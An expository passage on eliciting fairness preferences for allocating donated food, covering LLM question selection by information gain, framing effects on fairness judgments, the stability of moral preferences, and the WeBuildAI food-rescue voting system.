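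They tested this on 388 people, who each spent up to five minutes on one of three subjects: articles they might want to read, valid email addresses, or when it is ethical to steal a loaf of bread. GPT-4 then predicted their judgments on new cases. Its predictions were usually better after it had asked questions than after participants had described their preferences in a paragraph. On the bread question, the subject closest to fair division, the advantage was not statistically significant. GPT-4 could also imitate users well enough to stand in for them on articles and emails, but not on the bread question, so a specifier has reason to be wary of testing fairness vignettes on a simulated manager.

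GPT-4 chose its questions without calculating how useful they would be. Choudhury, Williamson and colleagues (2025), in *BED-LLM*, added that calculation, using a quantity called expected information gain:

information gain = uncertainty about the answer − average uncertainty about the answer if one already knew the truth.

The usual measure of uncertainty is entropy, in bits. A fair coin toss has an entropy of 1 bit and a certain outcome has 0. Choudhury and colleagues illustrate the formula with the game of 20 Questions, in which one player tries to identify the person another is thinking of. "Is this person European?" scores 0.97 − 0.17 = 0.80, because about half the candidates are European and the answer is usually clear for each one. "Does this person prefer thrash metal to death metal?" scores 0.89 − 0.88 = 0.01. The player couldn't predict the answer even if she knew who the person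 was, so she would learn almost nothing about the person's identity from it.

The dispatcher can score her own cases in the same way. Under the starting weights, there is a 38 per cent chance that the manager will favour P in the storeroom-and-poverty case, so the uncertainty is 0.96 bits. Even if the dispatcher knew the intended reading, the 20 per cent error rate would leave 0.72 bits of uncertainty, so the case is worth 0.24 bits. She can expect to learn more from a case in which P has 50 clients and no stock, Q has 150 clients and 200 boxes in stock, and half of each organisation's clients are poor. Under R1 and R4, each organisation gets 100 boxes, while under R2 and R3, P gets 50 and Q gets 150. Each pair of readings has a total weight of 0.5, so this case is worth 0.28 bits.

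That is a small improvement. If the dispatcher instead worded the original case clearly enough to make the manager's answers 90 per cent reliable, its value would rise to 0.46 bits. With only four readings on the list, she should spend her time making the case easy to understand.

On 20 Questions, choosing questions by information gain raised the success rate by an average of 37.4 percentage points compared with telling the model to ask questions. Choudhury and colleagues found that even GPT-4o often suggested candidates that earlier answers had excluded, and did so more as the game went on. Their program therefore discards any candidate that makes an earlier answer too unlikely. The dispatcher should instead keep readings that conflict with earlier answers but give them less weight, because a manager makes more mistakes about fairness than a player does about simple facts.

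Information gain treats all uncertainty alike, but some of it has no effect on the delivery. M R, Cherep and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Clarify Underspecified Intents Under Limited Interaction*, value a question by how much it improves the outcome:

value of a question = expected result of the best action after hearing the answer − expected result of the best action now.

One example is a request for a picture of a family at breakfast. An assistant could ask about the food or the wood of the table. If the picture is for a furniture catalogue, the question about the table is more useful, even if the assistant is equally unsure about both.

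The dispatcher wants a low shortfall. Suppose she will load the van according to one of R1 to R4. Under her starting weights, R1 is the best choice, with an expected shortfall of 0.16 (0.4 × 0 + 0.3 × 0.33 + 0.2 × 0.20 + 0.1 × 0.20). If the manager favours P in the storeroom-and-poverty case, R3 becomes the most likely reading, but R1 still has the lower expected shortfall, 0.179 compared with 0.184. If the manager chooses equal shares, R1's advantage grows. The dispatcher would deliver 200 boxes to each organisation after either answer, so asking only this question does not lower the expected shortfall.

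It can still be worth asking as the first of two questions. If the manager also favours P in the poverty-only case, the dispatcher should switch to R3, which reduces her expected shortfall to 0.08. M R and colleagues note that a question of little immediate value may lead to a useful one. They therefore trained a small language model on whole conversations in which some details of a picture were deliberately hidden, and rewarded it for the share of those details it had recovered by the end. With one question per hidden detail, training raised the share recovered from 27.7 to 78.2 per cent. Without questions, the model did no better than before training, so it had learned to ask rather than to guess. In a preregistered study with 76 people and 456 sessions, the trained model helped users match a target picture more closely, and with fewer questions, than the untrained version did. But the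 participants had the picture in front of them, whereas the manager may have nothing so definite to describe.

Models also have trouble knowing when to stop asking. When M R and colleagues let the trained models decide, the models stopped too early and recovered 7 to 13 percentage points less. Li, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Ask, Relax, or Act?*, found the opposite fault in larger general-purpose models. In their tasks, such as allocating objects among several people, a model should ask about a missing preference or objective only if no action is acceptable under every possibility. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra made the right decision in 92.57 per cent of 4,320 tasks, but 303 of its 321 errors came where it should have acted. On another set of tasks, its decisions improved considerably once the prompt specified what a reply had to contain, so the instructions were part of the problem. The dispatcher,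 too, can stop asking once one action is acceptable under every remaining reading. If only R1 and R2 remain and the organisations in the next delivery all have the same number of clients, she can load the van.

A specifier who uses a language model to write vignettes should still work out the allocations separately and check that they differ between readings. *On Open-Ended Information Seeking for Information Elicitation Agents* (2026) reports that models differ in which information they tend to seek, and that this shapes the sequence of questions. One model might keep asking about poverty and another about storage, whatever the manager had in mind.

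### Answers that mix readings

The manager may also give an answer that fits none of the readings. Suppose she gives P 110 boxes and Q 90 in the storeroom-and-poverty case, halfway between equal shares and the 120 and 80 of R3 and R4. She may want to divide half the boxes equally and half by poverty, much as the federal food programme combines poverty and unemployment in a 60/40 formula. Or she may only want to give the worse-off organisation a little extra.

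A more extreme case can distinguish the two. If P has 80 poor clients out of 100, Q has 20 out of 100 and their stock is the same, R3 gives P 160 boxes and Q 40. A manager who divides half the boxes by poverty would say 130 and 70, while one who wants to make a gesture might say 110 and 90 again.

Even if the answer is 130 and 70, the dispatcher can't tell whether the other half of the boxes should go equally to organisations or equally to clients, because P and Q have the same number of clients. For the original 600 boxes, combining R1 and R3 gives A, B and C 200, 225 and 175, while combining R2 and R3 gives them 150, 225 and 225. She should add both mixtures to her list as new readings, and the size case would distinguish between them.

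Extreme cases can also show how far people want to compensate for need. Yaari and Bar-Hillel reduced the vitamin that Smith got from each fruit once more, to 9.1 milligrams. Dividing the vitamin equally would now have left Jones with 2 grapefruit, and only 38 per cent of 52 respondents chose that division. Another 27 per cent let Jones keep 6 grapefruit and gave Smith the rest. Many people evidently want to compensate for need only up to a point. The dispatcher's manager might likewise accept R3 when it gives Q 80 boxes but object when Q has so few poor clients that R3 would give it only 10. If she objects, the dispatcher should ask for the smallest delivery she would accept and add it to the rule as a minimum.

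It helps to ask for a reason after each answer. In the study of the stolen bread, one participant said they would probably have no problem with stealing from a large corporation to feed a family, but would object to stealing from it for revenge. The question had not mentioned revenge, so a yes or no alone would not have revealed that condition. The manager's reason may also be practical, like the driver's worry about refrigerator space. If she gives Q fewer boxes because she assumes it lacks space for them, the dispatcher should tell her that both organisations have plenty of space and ask again.

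## How the question can determine the answer

In the vignettes, the dispatcher asks how many boxes P and Q should each get. She could also have asked how many boxes there should be for each client, or how full each storeroom should be after the delivery. The possible deliveries are the same under all three wordings, so a manager who already has a reading in mind should choose the same delivery each time. Experiments on fairness suggest that many people's choices would change with the wording.

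### Fines in euros and fines in days

In *Arbitrary Fairness in Reward and Punishments*, Evers, O'Donnell and Inbar (2022) asked 201 people about two Dutch chain stores that had underpaid their taxes. Company A made a profit of €1,500 a day and Company B €1,000. Some participants read that the government had fined A €75,000 and B €55,000. The others read that it had fined A 50 days' profit and B 55 days' profit, which comes to the same amounts. Participants rated the fines on a scale from −50, extremely unfair to A, to +50, extremely unfair to B. The average rating was −4.9 when the fines were in euros and +17.4 when they were in days. In both versions, people on average thought the fines were more unfair to the company whose fine was the larger number.

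Evers and colleagues call euros and days "units", but in the dispatcher's terms they are currencies. The unit of distribution is the company in both versions.

Perhaps participants assumed that the government had a good reason for setting the fines in days, or in euros, in which case the two ratings would not conflict. The next study therefore used points, which meant nothing outside the story. One worker, Brian, earns $0.50 per point and another, Max, earns $1. Their supervisor gives Brian a bonus of 25 points ($12.50) and Max 15 points ($15). People who saw the dollars thought this unfair to Brian (−17.0), while people who saw the points thought it unfair to Max (+7.5).

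Another possibility is that people didn't do the arithmetic. In a third study, with 813 participants, half saw the bonus in one currency only and half also saw it converted into the other. Without the conversion, the average rating was 3.4 for points and −17.6 for dollars, a gap of 21.0. With it, the ratings were −3.4 and −11.1, and the gap shrank to 7.8 (the ratings are rounded). Failure to do the arithmetic therefore explains most of the effect, but more than a third of the gap remained between two groups who had the same information and differed only in which currency they saw first.

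### When people do the dividing

Rating someone else's division may take less thought than making one. Evers and colleagues therefore ran three studies in which participants set the amounts themselves, saw their answer converted into the other currency, and could then change it. Each cell gives the average before and after the conversion.

| Task | Asked in points or days | Asked in money | Gap |
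|---|---|---|---|
| Set a fine for the less profitable company | €45,463, then €47,980 | €58,646, then €55,303 | €13,183, then €7,323 |
| Divide a bonus between Brian and Max (Brian's share of the money) | 43.8%, then 46.0% | 54.7%, then 51.2% | 10.9, then 5.2 |
| Divide a bonus with a partner (own share of the money) | 36.9%, then 42.2% | 56.9%, then 55.8% | 20.1, then 13.6 |

In the second task, 229 people had either 40 points or $35 to divide. An equal split of the points would give Brian a third of the money, and an equal split of the dollars would give him half. Brian's average share of the money in the points version was 43.8 per cent, so participants did not all split the points equally. A point is worth more to Max, so someone who wanted the largest total payout would favour him without having misunderstood anything. But that person would have no reason to give Brian more when dividing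 dollars, as people did on average.

In the third task, which involved real money, 200 pairs of people on a university campus threw small bags of corn at a hole in a board. A coin toss decided who would earn $0.25 per point and who would earn $0.50, and the lower-paid player then divided a bonus of either $5 or 14 points. Splitting the points equally gave that player less money than the other, yet those who divided points kept less than half the money even after a research assistant had told them what each share was worth. One who gave each player 7 points said he realised he was giving himself too little, but "it just feels so wrong to not split the bonus evenly".

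The fines may be closest to the dispatcher's problem. At the end of that study, 61 per cent of participants agreed that fines should take a company's profit into account even if the amounts then differ. The wording still affected these participants, who set higher fines when the question was in euros. A manager might likewise sincerely believe that deliveries should reflect need, and still give P and Q 100 boxes each because the form has a space for the number of boxes.

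Participants varied a lot around these averages. Depending on the study, between 36 and 74 per cent kept their answer after the conversion, and the rest revised it in many different ways. Those who kept their answer may have had a firm reading, or may just not have wanted to think about it again. All the participants were American. In an earlier experiment by Andreoni and Miller, by contrast, economics students dividing tokens did take account of what each token was worth to the recipient. Evers and colleagues, who mention this result, suspect that the experiment tested generosity towards a stranger, whereas Brian and Max had worked for the same bonus.

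### Dividing a total or dividing a change

The wording can also change which amount people think they are dividing. Harris and Joyce (1980) found that dividing a group's outcomes leaves its members with different final amounts than dividing its expenses. For example, two business partners might take in $300 and $100 and have joint costs of $200. If they split the costs equally, one keeps $200 and the other nothing. If they split what is left after costs equally, each keeps $100, and the first partner has paid all the costs. Both divisions are equal, and the difference need not come from a mistake in arithmetic.

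A later experiment used a story about five partners who sold plants at a flea market and earned different amounts. Some participants said how the partners should share the costs, and others said how they should share the profit or loss after costs. People treated losses differently from profits, and when the business had lost money, they divided the costs very differently from the net loss. *Biases in choices about fairness* describes equality as a rule of thumb that people keep to even where context and framing can change what counts as equal.

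The dispatcher could easily produce the same effect. Suppose P usually gets 150 boxes and Q 90, and this week there are only 200. If she asks how to share the cut of 40 boxes, the manager may take 20 from each, leaving P with 130 and Q with 70. If she asks how to share the 200 boxes, the manager may say 100 each.

Starting from last week's deliveries also makes people reluctant to take anything away. In an experiment reported in *Heuristics and biases in equity judgments* (Baron, 1993), 24 students imagined governing an island of equally needy bean growers and wheat growers. When both groups earned $30,000, at least half of the students refused a trade deal that would have given bean growers $40,000 and wheat growers $25,000. But when incomes already stood at $40,000 and $25,000, at least half refused a deal that would have brought both groups to $30,000. The typical student thus preferred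 whichever distribution was already in place. The sample was small, and Baron calls the result preliminary because students may have allowed for the resentment of growers who lost income. The manager might have the same worry about Q, which would be a good reason to phase in a new rule, but the dispatcher would still learn little from it about which rule the manager thinks fair.

### Asking the same person again

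Even when the wording stays the same, people don't always repeat their answers. Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues (2024), in *On The Stability of Moral Preferences*, asked people which of two patients should get the only available kidney. Participants answered 60 such questions in each of up to ten sessions over two weeks. Six of the questions recurred, with the patients' positions and the order of their details shuffled to make them harder to recognise. Stability is the share of a participant's answers to a repeated question that favoured the patient they chose more often, so it can't fall below 50 per cent.

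The larger of two studies analysed the answers of 52 people. Stability was at least 99 per cent on three easy questions, and 85.8, 86.4 and 87.9 per cent on three questions that divided the participants. Only five people gave the same answer every time to all six questions. If the manager's stability were about 86 per cent, like the average participant's on a hard question, two of her answers to the same case would differ about 24 per cent of the time (2 × 0.86 × 0.14). Boerstler and colleagues also cite an earlier study of dilemmas about sacrificing some people to save others, in which 8 to 20 per cent of participants changed their minds.

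Haste doesn't seem to be the cause of the instability. On the hard questions, people took longer over answers that went against their usual choice, for example 13.7 seconds on average compared with 9.1. The number of details doesn't explain much either, because the patients in one of the easy questions differed in as many respects as those in the hard ones. Participants' answers were less stable when their other answers implied that they would give the two patients similar priority. This suggests that people were inconsistent because the choice was close, although the study could not establish the cause. The participants were few, lived mostly in the United States and had no stake in the outcome.

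Boerstler and colleagues then trained a separate statistical model on each session's answers and compared the models' predictions for every possible pair of patients. For models of the same person from different sessions, the predictions matched on 79.6 per cent of the pairs, hardly more than the 73.4 per cent for models of different people. Some of this disagreement comes from the modelling, since predictions matched on only 88.6 per cent of the pairs even for models of an imaginary chooser who always followed one rule. Even so, people appear to change how they decide from one day to the next.

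This makes it harder to choose good cases. A specifier learns most about how someone weighs one consideration against another from close calls, but people's answers to them are also the least stable. *On the Pros and Cons of Active Learning for Moral Preference Elicitation* (2024) concludes that anyone who lets a program choose the questions must first consider how much a person's preferences and responses are likely to vary.

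A change of circumstances can have a similar effect. Ubeda (2010), in *The Consistency of Fairness Rules*, reports that studies have repeatedly found that decisions about fairness differ with the context. Bediou, Sacharin and colleagues (2012) had pairs of people earn a sum together and then bargain over it. Those who had produced less than half proposed an equal split, while those who had produced more than half made offers between an equal split and one proportional to what each had produced. If the dispatcher puts her cases to the directors of A, B and C, each director's answer will probably depend partly on which organisation in the case resembles their own.

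### Whether there was anything to find

One could conclude from this that the manager never had a particular interpretation of "equally" in mind. She wrote the word, the vignette specified what to equalize, and the dispatcher's wording of the question in effect determined the delivery.

This is too strong as a general claim. People who changed their ratings when they saw the dollars presumably cared about dollars already, and the points had kept them from noticing. Nearly everyone gave the same answer to the easy kidney questions every time. The conclusion fits better when the wording still affects a person's answer after she has seen all the figures, or when she changes her mind about a close call for no reason she can name. The manager may well have a reading that covers the extreme cases but none that covers P and Q.

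Even if she had none, her answer carries authority because the decision is hers. Baron objects to relying on answers like these when working out what is right. He thinks people's intuitions about fairness are often rules of thumb stretched beyond the situations in which they work, and he judges them by whether they lead to the greatest total benefit. Someone who used vignettes to discover what justice requires would have to answer his objection. The dispatcher only needs to know how the boxes should be divided according to the manager, who can decide that without having the correct theory of justice.

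But the decision has to be the manager's rather than the dispatcher's, and wording can blur this. In another of their studies, Evers and colleagues asked 311 people about a proposal in Luxembourg to fine extreme speeders 20 per cent of a month's income. On a scale from −50 to +50, its average acceptability was 1.1. It rose to 10.2 when the text explained that the fine replaced six days in jail and matched the wages a driver would have lost in that time. The difference only just reached statistical significance, but the method is easy to copy. A dispatcher who favoured R2 could describe it to her manager as two boxes for every client and leave out that C gets three times as many as A.

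A manager's answer counts as considered if she has seen what each option gives in every currency on the list and keeps to her choice when the question starts from a different currency. If she had no earlier interpretation of the instruction, the dispatcher should record her answer as a decision made that day.

### Reducing the effect of wording

The best-tested remedy is to show each option in all the currencies. In the four studies by Evers and colleagues that tried it, conversion closed between about a third and nearly two thirds of the gap. For the storeroom-and-poverty case, the dispatcher could print this table, with P's figure first in each cell:

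| | Option 1 | Option 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Boxes delivered | 100, 100 | 120, 80 |
| Boxes delivered per client | 1.0, 1.0 | 1.2, 0.8 |
| Boxes delivered per poor client | 1.7, 2.5 | 2.0, 2.0 |
| Boxes held after delivery, per client | 1.1, 1.5 | 1.3, 1.3 |

Each option gives an equal division in two rows. If the dispatcher printed only the top two rows, Option 1 would look like the only equal division. Extra rows for variants of R3 would make the table favour Option 2, so she should give each reading on her list exactly one row.

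She can also vary which row comes first. If the manager favours P when the table opens with poor clients but wants equal shares when it opens with boxes delivered, the order is determining the answer. Varying the order detects this problem but doesn't correct it. Averaging the two answers would give P 110 boxes and Q 90, which could be mistaken for the manager's wish to combine two principles, when in fact the manager went along with whichever row came first.

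Repeating a case in the same words detects slips and changes of mind, but not the effect of the wording, which can lead a manager to the same answer every time. The earlier calculation, in which two answers in favour of P raised the weight on R3 to 0.74, assumed that her errors were independent. Suppose instead that both cases open with the number of poor clients, and that there is a 30 per cent chance that this alone makes her favour P in both. Otherwise each answer is 80 per cent reliable, as before. The chance of two answers for P is then 0.3 + 0.7 × 0.64 = 0.748 if she meant R3, and 0.3 + 0.7 × 0.04 = 0.328 if she meant R1 or R2. For R4 it is 0.412. Multiplying by the starting weights and rescaling gives 0.36 for R3, 0.31 for R1, 0.23 for R2 and 0.10 for R4. The expected shortfall is now lower under R1 (0.17) than under R3 (0.22), so the dispatcher should go back to 200 boxes for each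 organisation.

Repetition also takes time, and people tire of it. Only 29 of the 82 people who began the larger kidney study answered all 600 questions. Boerstler and colleagues think a single session is enough where preferences are likely to be clear, or where a stability of 80 to 90 per cent is acceptable. For hard questions with serious consequences, they advise asking the same people again at different times. When the dispatcher repeats a case after a week, she should choose the one on which the delivery depends most and start from a different currency.

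There is less evidence that asking for reasons makes answers more stable, and Boerstler and colleagues suggest it as a subject for future research. A person can endorse a principle and still follow the question's wording, as the participants who wanted fines to reflect profit did. A reason is more useful if the dispatcher tests it. If the manager gives P more "because poor people need it", the dispatcher can show her a case that opens with boxes delivered and ask whether the same reason applies.

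The manager should also be free to answer that she needs more information. Baron describes a school exercise about a family of bears who gather different amounts of berries and must divide them fairly. His own answer was "not enough information given", because the fair division depends on what the bears expected when they set out. He notes that people in such experiments rarely complain of missing information, but also that researchers don't usually ask them about it. If the manager asks whether Q was promised its usual 90 boxes, she tells the dispatcher about a consideration that none of the readings includes.

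If the manager's answers keep changing after all this, the dispatcher should take it as a sign that there was no intended reading, but only after ruling out two other explanations. The manager may have misread a figure, which a second look will correct, or she may find the two options about equally good. Boerstler and colleagues point out that a person who picks either patient in a close call can still be following a consistent rule, but that the patients are not indifferent to the choice. Neither are the directors of P and Q. The earlier extreme case, with 80 poor clients for P and 20 for Q, helps to distinguish indifference from the lack of a reading. If the manager reliably favours P in that case, she cares about poverty and just found the original case close. If her answer still depends on which row comes first, the dispatcher should stop asking what she meant, and can instead show her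 the full table and ask her to decide.

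## WeBuildAI: a food-rescue rule built from stakeholders' judgments

So far the dispatcher has questioned one manager, but a charity may want a rule that reflects the judgments of everyone with a stake in it. That was the aim of the food-rescue project in Pittsburgh. The non-profit 412 Food Rescue finds a use for surplus food from donors such as grocery stores. When a donor calls, a dispatcher decides which recipient organisation, such as a food pantry or a shelter, should get the food, and a volunteer who has seen the trip on an app drives it there. *WeBuildAI* (Lee, Kusbit and colleagues, 2019) describes how the researchers worked with the charity for a year to build a rule that recommends recipients.

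The charity wanted to reduce the workload of its dispatchers, who could each have more than 100 donations to place on a busy day. It also wanted to spread the food more equitably, since a fifth of the recipient organisations were getting 70 per cent of the donations. Nobody had planned this imbalance, but dispatchers often chose what was convenient and most easily remembered the organisations they had used recently. Many donors are in wealthier areas, so sending more food to poor neighbourhoods could mean longer drives for volunteers. The staff were unsure how much extra driving to accept, and each had been interpreting the charity's mission in their own way.

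### A model of each participant

The researchers recruited 23 participants: the three staff members who oversaw the matching, eight people from recipient organisations, six volunteers and six people from donors. (A couple who took part together count as one.) All of them judged possible recipients by the same eight factors:

| Factor | What it records |
|---|---|
| Travel time | minutes between donor and recipient organisation |
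| Recipient size | number of clients served each month |
| Food access | how easily people in the clients' neighbourhood can get fresh, healthy food |
| Income level | median household income in that neighbourhood |
| Poverty rate | share of people there below the federal poverty line |
| Last donation | weeks since 412 Food Rescue last sent the organisation anything |
| Total donations | number of donations it sent in the last three months, each a carload of 60 meals |
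| Donation type | common (bread or produce) or uncommon (such as meat or dairy) |

The factors came from an earlier study in which the researchers asked stakeholders what a fair allocation would be. The researchers kept the factors that people mentioned most often and that had reliable data. They left out addresses and types of organisation because participants might have used these to guess the clients' race, gender or age.

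In the first session, a web program showed participants two randomly generated organisations, and they chose which should get a donation. Each participant answered 40 to 50 such questions in an hour, thinking aloud. These comparisons are vignettes, but unlike the dispatcher's P and Q, they were not chosen to separate particular readings.

The researchers then fitted a statistical model to each person's answers. The model gives every organisation a score, which is a weighted sum of its factors:

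score = weight₁ × factor₁ + weight₂ × factor₂ + …

The weights differ from person to person. People don't always choose the organisation with the higher score, so the model also needs to allow for inconsistency. A random utility model does this by assuming that the benefit a person sees in each option varies from one occasion to the next, and that she picks whichever option looks better at the time. In the version that Lee and colleagues used, the Thurstone-Mosteller model, the perceived benefit follows a bell curve centred on the score. Procaccia (2026), one of the researchers, explains the model in a lecture at Harvard and gives each bell curve a variance of ½. The difference between two of them then has a variance of 1, so

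probability of choosing X over Y = Φ(score of X − score of Y),

where Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution.

For example, suppose a volunteer's model has a weight of 1.5 on poverty and −1 on travel time, with each factor scaled to run from 0 to 1. X is at 0.6 for poverty and 0.5 for travel time, so it scores 0.9 − 0.5 = 0.4. Y is at 0.2 for both and scores 0.3 − 0.2 = 0.1. The probability that she will choose X is then Φ(0.3), or 62 per cent, under the model. If the weight on poverty were 3, it would be 82 per cent, so if she chooses X, her answer is some evidence for the higher weight. The computer adjusts all the weights until they fit her answers as well as possible.

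The score represents how much a participant thinks a delivery would benefit society, not how much he or she would gain from it. Lee and colleagues also tried more complicated models, including neural networks and decision trees, but the weighted sum predicted people's answers best and was the easiest to explain.

In the second session, participants wrote a scoring rule by hand, deciding such things as how many points an organisation should get for a high poverty rate. They tried the rule on a few new comparisons. Afterwards, 13 of them answered another 50 to 100 comparisons to retrain their learned model. In the first session, one volunteer had sometimes favoured larger organisations and sometimes smaller ones. While writing his rule he decided that size should not matter, and he used the new comparisons to check whether he could stick to that.

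In the third session, participants chose between the two models. Each had answered 50 fresh comparisons, and a researcher showed them how well each model predicted those answers and went through the cases where the models disagreed. Participants did not know which model was which until they had chosen. Of the 15 who got this far, 10 preferred the learned model and 5 the rule they had written. Among the 14 for whom there are figures, the learned models predicted 83 per cent of the answers on average and the handwritten rules 78 per cent, where chance would give 50. The accuracy of the learned models ranged from 56 to 94 per cent. Many participants had also finished the learned model last, so they may have preferred it partly because it was more up to date.

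Not everyone chose between the models on accuracy. A man who ran a shelter and food pantry chose his handwritten rule, although it predicted 76 per cent of his answers and the learned model predicted 90 per cent. He thought that a policy should come from principles, and he did not trust his own case-by-case answers. A staff member's handwritten rule favoured poor neighbourhoods, but the comparisons reminded her of real deliveries and she gave more weight to travel time. She chose the learned model because she thought it better reflected what matters in practice. The form of the question had changed her priorities, much as it changed the fines and bonuses in the experiments by Evers and colleagues, but here she saw both results before she chose.

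### Counting the votes

When a donation comes in, the computer uses each participant's model to rank all the organisations that could take it, and counts that ranking as the person's vote. Procaccia calls this approach virtual democracy. Each decision takes account of how 23 people would probably have voted, without asking them to vote on every one of the more than 100 donations that come in each day.

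The Borda rule combines the votes by giving each option points for its place in every voter's ranking and adding up the points. With three options, first place earns two points, second place one and third place none.

Lee and colleagues asked participants how much influence each group should have. All but one thought it should depend on the group's role. On average, they gave 46 per cent of the votes to the charity's staff, 24 per cent to recipient organisations, 19 per cent to volunteers and 11 per cent to donors. Participants favoured the staff because staff know the whole operation. They ranked donors last, as did most donors, because donors are no longer involved once the food has left. Each group's votes are shared equally among its members, so a staff member has about 15 votes out of 100 and a person from a recipient organisation has 3.

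To see how much the weights matter, suppose one carload of food could go to any of three recipients, A, B and C. For simplicity, suppose the members of each stakeholder group agree with one another.

| Group | Votes | Ranking | Points for A | Points for B | Points for C |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Staff | 46 | A, B, C | 92 | 46 | 0 |
| Recipients | 24 | C, B, A | 0 | 24 | 48 |
| Volunteers | 19 | B, C, A | 0 | 38 | 19 |
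| Donors | 11 | C, A, B | 11 | 0 | 22 |
| Total | 100 | | 103 | 108 | 89 |

B wins, although only the volunteers ranked it first. If the four groups had equal influence, C would win with five points to B's four and A's three. If the groups kept their unequal votes but only first-place rankings counted, A would win with 46. The recipient therefore depends on the voting rule and the weights as well as on the participants' models.

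The result can also depend on which other organisations are on the list. The computer leaves out those that are closed or can't handle the type of food on offer. If C is closed that afternoon, staff and donors still prefer A to B, and recipients and volunteers still prefer B to A, but A now wins by 57 votes to 43.

Lee and colleagues chose the Borda rule partly because it is simple and partly because it tolerates mistakes in the models. Procaccia informally summarises the theory as saying that errors in predicting voters' rankings are unlikely to reverse the order of two options if they are far enough apart in points. Each of the six volunteers has just over three votes. If one volunteer's model wrongly put C above B, B would drop to about 105 points and still win. If two models made that mistake, B would drop to about 102, and A would win. When the totals are this close, the dispatcher shouldn't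 rely much on the order.

The computer was meant to recommend organisations to a human dispatcher at 412 Food Rescue, who would make the final choice. The screen shows the top twelve organisations, with each one's points and its average place in each group's rankings. Almost all participants were glad that a person would decide. One staff member said that a computer would never know which organisation loves peaches and makes peach pies. Others hoped that the recommendations would reduce favouritism. But the arrangement gives the staff more power than their 46 votes alone would, since the dispatcher can pass over the top-ranked organisation.

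### A test on past donations

The researchers tried the rule on 1,760 donations that dispatchers had placed between March and August 2018, and compared its choice for each with the dispatcher's. There were 380 eligible organisations.

| | Dispatchers | WeBuildAI rule |
|---|---|---|
| Gini index of donations per organisation | 68 | 42 |
| Median number of donations per organisation | 2 | 4 |
| Most donations to any organisation | 59 | 20 |
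| Share going to the half that received least | about 5% | about 20% |
| Median poverty rate in the clients' neighbourhood | 18.3% | 21.6% |
| Median household income there | $42,255 | $40,275 |
| Median distance | 6.15 miles | 5.5 miles |

The Gini index measures inequality. It would be 0 if every organisation got the same number of donations and 100 if one organisation got them all. The rule thus distributed donations more equally than the dispatchers did, sent more food to poor neighbourhoods and did not lengthen the drives.

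Choosing recipients at random gave a Gini index of 32, which is even more equal. Random choice would therefore have been enough, without the 23 models, if the only aim were equal numbers of donations. The models added a preference for need. The rule favoured poorer neighbourhoods, while the neighbourhoods that dispatchers served had about the same poverty rates as those of the recipient organisations in general.

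The comparison may somewhat overstate the rule's advantage. The simulation included opening hours and the types of food an organisation could handle, but dispatchers face other constraints too. For example, a dispatcher who sent food to a distant pantry because two nearer ones had declined it would look inefficient in past records. Finding out how much of the improvement remains in practice would require a trial with real deliveries.

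### Equal for organisations or for clients

Lee and colleagues, rather than the participants, defined equity as giving donations to recipients with greater need, and efficiency as the distance the food travels. Shirali, Finocchiaro and Abebe (2024), in *Participatory Objective Design via Preference Elicitation*, observe that in standard allocation problems the designer sets the goal and participants can't influence it afterwards. The Pittsburgh participants had more say, because someone who thought poverty irrelevant could give it no weight. But they couldn't add a factor. "Total donations" covers only food from 412 Food Rescue, so nobody could build a model that, like R4, counted the food an organisation already had. Feeding America's old queue didn't count that food either.

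The participants agreed on need, all giving priority to poorer neighbourhoods and to those with less access to food. Travel distance was among the top three factors in every group's average model. Participants disagreed, even among the staff, about the size of the organisation. Some favoured larger organisations, some favoured smaller ones, and several gave the most points to medium-sized ones.

Size is the factor that separates R1 from R2. If organisations are the unit of distribution, a pantry with 500 clients has no better claim to a donation than an after-school programme with 20, whereas if clients are the unit, the pantry should get 25 times as much food. The comparisons included no direct question about which unit is right, and a person's preference for one size over another does not reveal their view. Someone may favour small organisations because dispatchers overlook them, or large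 ones because they can hand out perishable food faster.

Voting on individual donations doesn't resolve the question either. If some models favour large organisations and others small ones, their votes partly cancel out, and the result may be close to a rule that ignores size. Such a rule treats organisations as the unit, although perhaps nobody wanted that.

The weighted sum is another obstacle. It can add points for each client and subtract points for each past donation, but each donation subtracts the same number from a large organisation as from a small one. Suppose a participant's model uses only these two factors, and 200 extra clients outweigh two past donations. An organisation with 300 clients will then stay two donations ahead of one with 100. If there are four donations, the larger organisation gets three and the smaller gets one, which is equal per client. If there are twelve,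 they get seven and five, but equal shares per client would be nine and three. Lee and colleagues tried formulas that multiplied factors together, but with so few answers from each person, the predictions got worse.

The test has the same limitation, because its Gini index counts donations per organisation. Under the rule, the median organisation received four donations, or 240 meals. That is 12 meals per client for an organisation with 20 clients and 0.48 for one with 500, and both sizes occurred among the participants' organisations. If these were the only two recipients, the Gini index would be 0 counted by organisation and 46 counted by client. Lee and colleagues report no measure of meals per client, so a charity can't tell from the fall from 68 to 42 whether its clients are being treated more equally.

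A specifier who copied the method could ask every participant about the dispatcher's size case, in which P has 50 clients and Q has 150, before building any models. If participants disagreed, the charity would at least know that it had to settle the matter.

### Who took part, and what it cost them

The people who eat the food had no vote, so staff of the recipient organisations spoke for them. Lee and colleagues explain that these organisations don't usually tell clients where the food comes from, so clients know little about how food rescue works or how it affects volunteers and donors. The charity also had no contact details for clients, for privacy reasons. The researchers had interviewed clients in the earlier study that supplied the eight factors, so clients may have influenced what the models could take into account. But they had no influence on the weights, and a pantry manager is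 not a neutral substitute, since she may care about regular deliveries and storage space while her clients may care more about what is in the boxes.

The other participants were volunteers who had answered an email from the charity. All but one were white, which Lee and colleagues say reflects the makeup of volunteers and non-profit staff in Pittsburgh. The researchers planned to recruit clients and members of minorities in the next round.

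Taking part was a lot of work. Participants attended four or five individual sessions over a year, and some also came to a workshop. The four main sessions took each person at least four hours, not counting the comparisons they answered at home. Participants were paid $10 an hour. Only 15 of the 23 finished, and the others left because their schedules or jobs had changed.

All 23 models nevertheless voted in the test. For the eight people who left early, the researchers used the learned models, which predicted about 82 per cent of their answers correctly. These people left before they could compare two models and pick the one they agreed with. They included four of the six donors, so most of the donors' 11 votes came from models that nobody had approved.

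The process also benefited participants in ways that a default or a telephone call would not have. All 15 said it had made them see the rule and the charity as fairer. One staff member had assumed that volunteers cared mostly about short drives, and learned from their models that many did not. Staff members also discovered how differently they had been weighing poverty, income and food access. One volunteer, though, trusted the charity less after seeing that the staff put little weight on the factors she considered most important, even though she still called the rule fair.

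### Objections to adding up preferences

Robertson and Salehi (2020), in *What If I Don't Like Any Of The Choices?*, question the idea of designing a system by collecting individual preferences and combining them. They argue that this approach assumes that people have fixed preferences among the available options, that these preferences capture everything relevant about their values and needs, and that some way of combining the preferences shows what is best for the group.

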